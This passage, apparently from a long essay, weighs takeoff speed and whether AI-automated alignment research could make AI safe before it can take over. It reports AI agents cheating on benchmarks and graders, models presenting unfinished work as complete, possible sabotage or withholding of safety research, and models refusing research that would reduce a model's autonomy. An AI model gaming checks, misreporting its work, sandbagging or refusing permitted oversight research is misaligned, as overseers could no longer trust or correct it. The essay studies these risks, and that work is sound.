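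Much of the labour he describes would also come after the sweet spot. He accepts that AI good enough to run all safety research without people could probably take over if people put it in charge and it wanted to. Less capable systems could still help a great deal under human supervision. In Greenblatt's rough timeline, AI raises safety research to about 2.5 times its old pace in one year and about four times in the next, before it is ready to run the work alone. Those two years would produce about six and a half years of research at the old pace, which is useful but far less than millions of researcher-years.

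Greenblatt and his critics therefore disagree about how much work it takes to get from AI that can do research to AI that could take over, and how much it takes to make the more powerful AI safe. Nobody has measured either. The estimates of r discussed earlier are for capabilities research, and there is no similar estimate for safety.

### Counting the labour

The amount of work AI could do for safety in a given interval is:

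labour = number of AI workers × speed × duration × share assigned to safety

Speed is measured relative to a human researcher, so the first two factors together give the number of researcher-equivalents. A million researcher-equivalents do about 83,000 researcher-years of work in a month, or two million researcher-years in two years. If a tenth of them work on safety, they do about 8,300 researcher-years of safety work in a month, or 200,000 in two years.

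A million AI researchers is a fairly cautious number for a leading company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. If OpenAI used a twentieth of its capacity for research and the rest for customers, the central estimate would give a million researchers. This assumes that AI as good as an expert takes no more computing power to run than today's models.

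Counting researcher-years overstates the benefit, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of workers, so a thousand times as many workers produce only about 32 times as much. The table compares the tenth of the AI workers assigned to safety, which is 100,000 workers at human speed, with a hypothetical field of 1,000 human researchers.

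| Length of the interval | Labour for safety at a 10% share | Time 1,000 people would need, with no loss from parallel work | Time they would need if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 8,300 researcher-years | 8.3 years | 10 months |
| Six months | 50,000 researcher-years | 50 years | 5 years |
| Two years | 200,000 researcher-years | 200 years | 20 years |

The discount reduces two centuries of progress to two decades. That would still be a lot for a young field, but ten months of progress might not be enough to solve a problem that has remained unsolved after years of work.

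A few fast AI workers lose less to coordination than many slow ones with the same total capacity. Suppose safety research gets 2,500 AI workers who think 40 times as fast as people, which is the same 100,000 researcher-equivalents. They would outnumber human researchers by only two and a half to one, so they would lose little to coordination. In one month they would do what the human field does in about five years, whereas the slower, more numerous workers would do what it does in ten months. Companies that want the most safety research from a short interval should therefore prefer a few very fast systems to many slow ones, if their chips allow it.

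Extra time also helps more than a larger share of the workforce. With λ at 0.5, doubling the interval doubles the output, but doubling the share assigned to safety raises it by only about 41%. Extending the interval from one month to two raises output as much as increasing the share from 10% to 40%. This supports Carlsmith's case for slowing down in the sweet spot, if companies keep their AI working on safety during the slowdown.

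Safety research is also limited by the computing power available for experiments. A safety team with 100,000 AI workers and hardly any chips for testing their ideas would spend most of its time waiting, as Erdil expects of capabilities researchers. Safety's share of experimental computing power may therefore matter as much as its share of workers. Safety research has an advantage if its experiments really do need less computing power, but researchers can answer some questions only by studying the largest models.

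Some steps also have to be done in sequence. Suppose each experiment takes a week and researchers need its result to design the next. However many researchers there are, they can do only four experiments in a month and 104 in two years. A million researchers working for a month are therefore a poor substitute for fifty thousand working for two years, although they do only about a sixth less labour in total.

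The larger team does 83,000 researcher-years of work in its month and the smaller team does 100,000 in its two years, but the smaller team can learn from 26 times as many rounds of results.

### How continuity and speed affect the interval

Suppose AI's ability rises along a single scale, and AI can do months of expert work at 100 points and could take over at 140. If ability rises steadily by two points a month, AI takes 20 months to get from the first level to the second. At 20 points a month, it takes two months. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, and the interval is shorter in the second only because progress is faster.

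Now suppose that ability still rises by two points a month on average, but in jumps of 200 points every 100 months. Four times out of five, a jump carries AI past both thresholds at once, so there is no interval. One time in five, AI lands between them and stays there for more than eight years. The average interval is still 20 months. Small steps therefore matter because they make it very likely that people get an interval, even if it is brief.

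Smooth progress can create a period when AI does months of expert work but can't yet take over only if the threshold for expert work is lower. If AI could take over at 95 points, it would be dangerous before it could do months of expert work, however gradually it improved. Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars suggests that the two thresholds are close together. His arguments for sudden jumps suggest that AI might pass both in one jump. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

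Stronger defences raise the takeover threshold, as Carlsmith points out, but they add much more time if AI progress is slow. Suppose they raise the threshold by one point a month. If AI gains two points a month, the interval doubles from 20 months to 40. If AI gains 20 points a month, the two-month interval grows by about three days. AI could help people build defences faster, though repairing software would be easier to speed up than replacing parts of an electricity grid.

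People might not know when the interval was about to end, because a model only slightly better than several harmless ones might be able to take over. A company that planned to slow down at the edge of the sweet spot would need to measure both its AI and the world's defences well enough to find that edge.

Christiano used to give a slow takeoff about a two in three chance, but a reader of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that he now gives it 40%. He defines slow takeoff by world output, which can accelerate sharply even if AI's abilities grow smoothly. The lower estimate therefore doesn't imply that he has stopped expecting an interval between AI that does months of expert work and AI that could take over, but it is a reason to expect a shorter one.

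### What the 2026 forecasts imply

The forecasts in earlier sections give a rough idea of how long the gap between the two could be. If the recent trend in time horizons continues, AI will succeed at month-long tasks half the time by spring 2027, and at three-month tasks half the time by about October 2027. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027, at the end of the year for which Christiano gave it a one-in-three chance if nobody slowed down. By then, AI would have been able to do month-long expert tasks for about six months and three-month tasks for only a few weeks.

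If AI equivalent to a million researchers were available and a tenth of it worked on safety, it would do 50,000 researcher-years of safety work in six months. If λ is 0.5, that is about five years of progress by the imaginary human field. If superintelligence arrived in spring 2027 instead, there would be almost no time between AI that can do month-long tasks and AI that could take over.

These dates use a 50% success rate on tidy tasks. If safety research needs an 80% success rate, the trend puts month-long tasks in the summer of 2028, after the end of Christiano's one-year forecast. Reliable AI for months of expert work would then come too late in his fastest scenarios. People would have to rely on AI for shorter tasks that they could divide and check, which it can already do in some fields.

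Most of Christiano's probability lies outside that year, and other forecasters expect much more time. If Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is right and takeover capability doesn't come much earlier, AI could be doing months of expert work for more than a decade before it could seize control. People would then have time to learn from many generations of these systems, and the size of the AI workforce would matter much less.

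## Whether work done in the interval would reduce the danger

Safety work done by AI in the interval would reduce the danger only if people could judge it and the AI did its best at it. Fifty thousand researcher-years of work wouldn't make anyone safer if much of it was wrong and people couldn't tell which parts. Safety research also has to keep up with capabilities research, which the same AI would be speeding up, and what researchers learn from weaker systems has to hold for stronger ones.

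### Judging the research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a measurable score, such as how well a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the score has improved. Results in sciences such as biology take more interpretation, but experiments usually expose bad ideas eventually. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and experts keep disagreeing. Research can be very original without being conceptual in this sense, as with relativity, which physicists could test.

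A lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of work, partly because researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out which dangers to prepare for, or whether a set of results makes a good case that a new system is safe. Researchers can't settle the safety question by releasing the system and observing it, because the result might be catastrophic.

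He hopes that AI can use the experimental work to make the conceptual work easier to judge. Suppose an AI is good at string theory but has never seen the field's latest results. Researchers could ask physicists from other fields to get those results from it, by having copies of the AI debate each other or by breaking the problem into parts. If a method works on questions that somebody can already answer, there is more reason to trust it on questions that nobody can, though philosophy may be too different from physics for success in physics to carry over.

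AI can already do some of the experimental work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Results were scored on a scale from 0, where the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000, but some of them cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model give that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

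*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents' attempts to mitigate ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not. The best of roughly 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. But starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so they don't seem to need much guidance on problems like these.

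These problems had a score, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about work that has none. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI with no hidden motives could still lead people to approve a dangerous system. Developers train AI to produce research that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Correct results can also mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a new system is safe, then read ten reassuring papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to one. If all ten rest on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of danger near one in three. Bowkis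 and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. A hundred thousand copies may do a great deal of work, but they would provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate researchers.

### Whether the AI would do its best

An AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended would have a reason not to help them discover this. It might slant its research towards reassuring conclusions, or it might do mediocre work and withhold its best ideas. Withholding ideas would be harder to notice, because checking the work for errors wouldn't show reviewers that the AI could have done better.

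In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, or secretly working to gain power. If the first AI systems that match expert researchers are built in much the same way, they may not scheme either. He isn't convinced by the argument that any AI capable of serious science would reflect on what it really wants and decide to disempower humanity. One reason is that an AI could contribute to a long research programme by doing one limited task after another, without any long-term goal of its own.

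The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models from 2025 would deliberately sabotage safety research when given simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much safer than hidden sabotage, but it leaves the work undone. The test could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it. In 36% of the cases where Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it mentioned that it might be in a test.

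There is much more evidence that AI misreports its work for less sinister reasons. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult projects to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts and presented the work as complete. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Having a second copy review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work was done, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He doubts this was intentional sabotage and thinks training had rewarded the models for work that looked successful.

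Other tests found similar behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that agents explicitly reason about how to fool the programs that grade them, sometimes while referring to an instruction not to cheat.

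Models probably behave worst on impossible tasks, and newer models may be more honest. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree and a quick human review doesn't help much. Most of Carlsmith's conceptual research is work of this kind, so AI may become reliable at running experiments while still giving poor advice on whether a system is safe.

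### Whether safety would keep up

Suppose that, without AI's help, companies would need ten years to build AI that could take over, and safety researchers would need eight years to learn how to make it safe. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the safety researchers still finish first, but their margin shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. In that time, companies would have to adopt the new methods, and governments might have to require them. If AI makes safety research only five times as fast, while still speeding up the companies' work tenfold, the dangerous system arrives after 12 months and the safety methods after 19.

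There are good reasons to expect safety research to speed up less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often tell from a number whether they have succeeded, and they can retry a failed training run. Safety researchers who wrongly judge a system safe might not get a second attempt. Alignment is also a young field, so Carlsmith expects a shortage of excellent examples to train AI on and of experts to give it feedback. Redwood Research adds that if a model oversells its work, a company needs a more capable and therefore more dangerous model to get the same amount of useful safety research.

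Companies, like safety researchers, will spend heavily on making AI reliable at work that is difficult to judge, because they want AI that can devise a business strategy or look for a cancer treatment. Carlsmith warns that this help may come late, because during an intelligence explosion companies might put nearly all their AI to work on improving AI and turn to biology only when their systems were already much more dangerous.

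Even AI that is worse at safety research than at capabilities research would be worth using for safety. In the example above, where AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold, safety research would be seven months late if AI sped it up fivefold, and seven years late if people did it without AI.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Many plans for AI safety rely on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. If the next generation is only slightly more capable, the current one may be able to do the research needed to align it. A large jump would put that research beyond the current generation's ability, which is why continuous progress matters so much to these plans.

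The evidence is mixed on whether methods developed on small models also work on larger ones. The best methods in the study by Chen and colleagues still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on. But when Anthropic tried its agents' best method from the April study on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the ones in the experiment, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests that this may be because the trial was an early one, which tested only one idea and used a simple score. We can't learn much from either study about AI that is far more capable than people.

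Smaller steps also mean more steps, and each is a chance to approve a dangerous system by mistake. Five large steps with a 10% risk each have a 59% chance of all going well. With ten steps of half the size, the chance is 60% if the risk falls to 5% each, and 82% if it falls to 2%. So smaller steps make the whole path noticeably safer only if halving a step more than halves its risk.

A new ability could also invalidate many safety results at once, even if AI improves smoothly. Researchers often catch today's models misbehaving because the models write out their plans first. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a future model that learns to influence its own training. All earlier results that assumed this was impossible would then fail at once, even if the model were only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

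Takeoff speed also affects who works on these problems. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* (2022), a post about work on AI risk, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that in a fast takeoff the danger would never look much more obvious than it did then, so people who already worried about catastrophe would do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems would appear first in ordinary products, and companies would assign many people to them. Shlegeris had once thought that only alignment researchers would pursue debate between AI systems, for example. He came to think that developers would try simple versions of it anyway, because using AI to help check AI is an obvious idea.

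On that view, people who worry about catastrophe should work out what the much larger industry will neglect. Shlegeris describes this as a collaboration across time with future developers who may not be cautious enough. The work requires answering technical questions and also predicting what those developers will notice, and when.

The events of 2026 fit his account of a slow takeoff fairly well. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, examined nearly 7,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it had become "lazy", stopping its thinking too early and choosing the easiest action instead of the best one. Anthropic blamed programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. The customer who found the problem had no special interest in preventing catastrophe, and the company had a commercial reason to fix it. But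 customers notice unfinished code more easily than a subtly overconfident safety assessment, so companies may neglect the problems that matter most.

The Global Priorities Project, a research group, argued earlier that much more safety work would get done in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. It concluded that people should try to make takeoff slow, but that researchers should concentrate on what would help in a fast takeoff, because so few others would be working on safety in that case. If a thousand people will work on safety in a slow takeoff and only ten in a fast one, an extra researcher adds 0.1% to the total in the first case and 10% in the second.

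### Starting sooner to go slower

If researchers learn most during takeoff, it might be worth starting takeoff sooner to make it last longer. The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its writers could find for this view. They believed OpenAI held it, but did not fully accept it themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that an early AGI would make coordination easier and probably lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

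A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use to train AI but haven't yet. If the largest training run uses a thousandth of the computing power a company could obtain, the company can scale up a promising new method a thousandfold almost at once, whereas it can only double the scale if the run already uses half. On this argument, a ban on large training runs could be dangerous, because chips would pile up until the ban ended. Waiting might also make coordination harder. In 2023 there were only a few leading companies, all Western, and most said they took the risk seriously.

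The post concedes that if takeoff were equally slow either way, it would be safer for AGI to arrive later. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if hurrying makes takeoff slower. One reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology.

Another reader treated a pause as trading time during takeoff for time before it. If better chips and better algorithms contribute equally to progress, and chips keep improving during a pause, a six-month pause now might shorten takeoff by about three months. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. A third reader thought that, for alignment research, a month of takeoff was worth ten months beforehand, because earlier researchers had made assumptions that proved wrong once they could study better models.

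Ten may be reasonable for experiments on powerful AI, but other preparations depend mainly on how much time passes. If negotiating a treaty and training its inspectors takes three years, and takeoff lasts one year, people have to start at least two years before takeoff, however much extra AI labour there is during that year.

The argument about unused computing power also looks weaker now that AI does much of the work of improving AI. Using up an overhang would prevent a sudden increase in chips, but it wouldn't prevent AI from finding better algorithms for the chips companies already have. More chips would also let companies run more AIs as researchers, which could make takeoff faster. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to research or training, so buying chips early doesn't rule out a sudden increase later.

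### Other uses of the time, and ways to get more of it

AI could reduce the danger without solving alignment. It could forecast what the next systems will be able to do, or repair software before attackers find the flaws. It could also help design chips that report how people are using them, so that governments could check whether others were keeping an agreement. Carlsmith thinks people could judge most of this work more easily than conceptual alignment research. An AI with bad intentions could still cause trouble, and he thinks using AI in the military to enforce limits on AI development would be unusually dangerous.

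He also thinks slowing down would still be extremely important even if AI could do all alignment research. Trying to finish that research during an intelligence explosion would be very risky, and extra time would give people a better chance of noticing a mistake.

Christiano's view of current methods strengthens the case for more time. Patel reports that he expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. Several approaches together might do better. If four each had a 40% chance of working and were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 87%. If they all failed for the same reason, four would be no better than one. Even if one worked, people would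 have to recognise which one it was before relying on it.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He warns that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Mowshowitz describes the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

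Others would rather pause later. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause lasting decades, but wants a backup in case governments can't agree on one. In the backup plan, the most safety-minded companies would stop together when they were about to build superintelligence. They would then have as long as their lead over the next company, for example six months, to do alignment research with the best AI available. Alexander objects to demands that such companies stop now, whatever their rivals do, because stopping now would give up the lead that the backup needs.

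In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody else stopped. That would use up only part of its lead. He also doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause that depends on what others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

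Alexander's backup works only if the lead still exists when the companies want to use it. If someone steals a company's best model in the first week of a six-month pause, most of the lead is gone. Companies therefore have a good reason to improve security well before the last moment, as Christiano proposes, whether or not they also stop their research now.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. He adds that a plan that fails if superintelligence arrives later is also bad. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' study of historical jumps, thinks people worry too much about stopping for too long. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that people are unlikely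 to forget about a technology as valuable as AI.

A pause could also come too early to win much support. In Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil, one speaker worried that if companies paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. More capable AI might make the danger clearer, but it would leave less time to act. Patel adds in a summary of the conversation that if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty, it makes little sense to antagonise China in the meantime.
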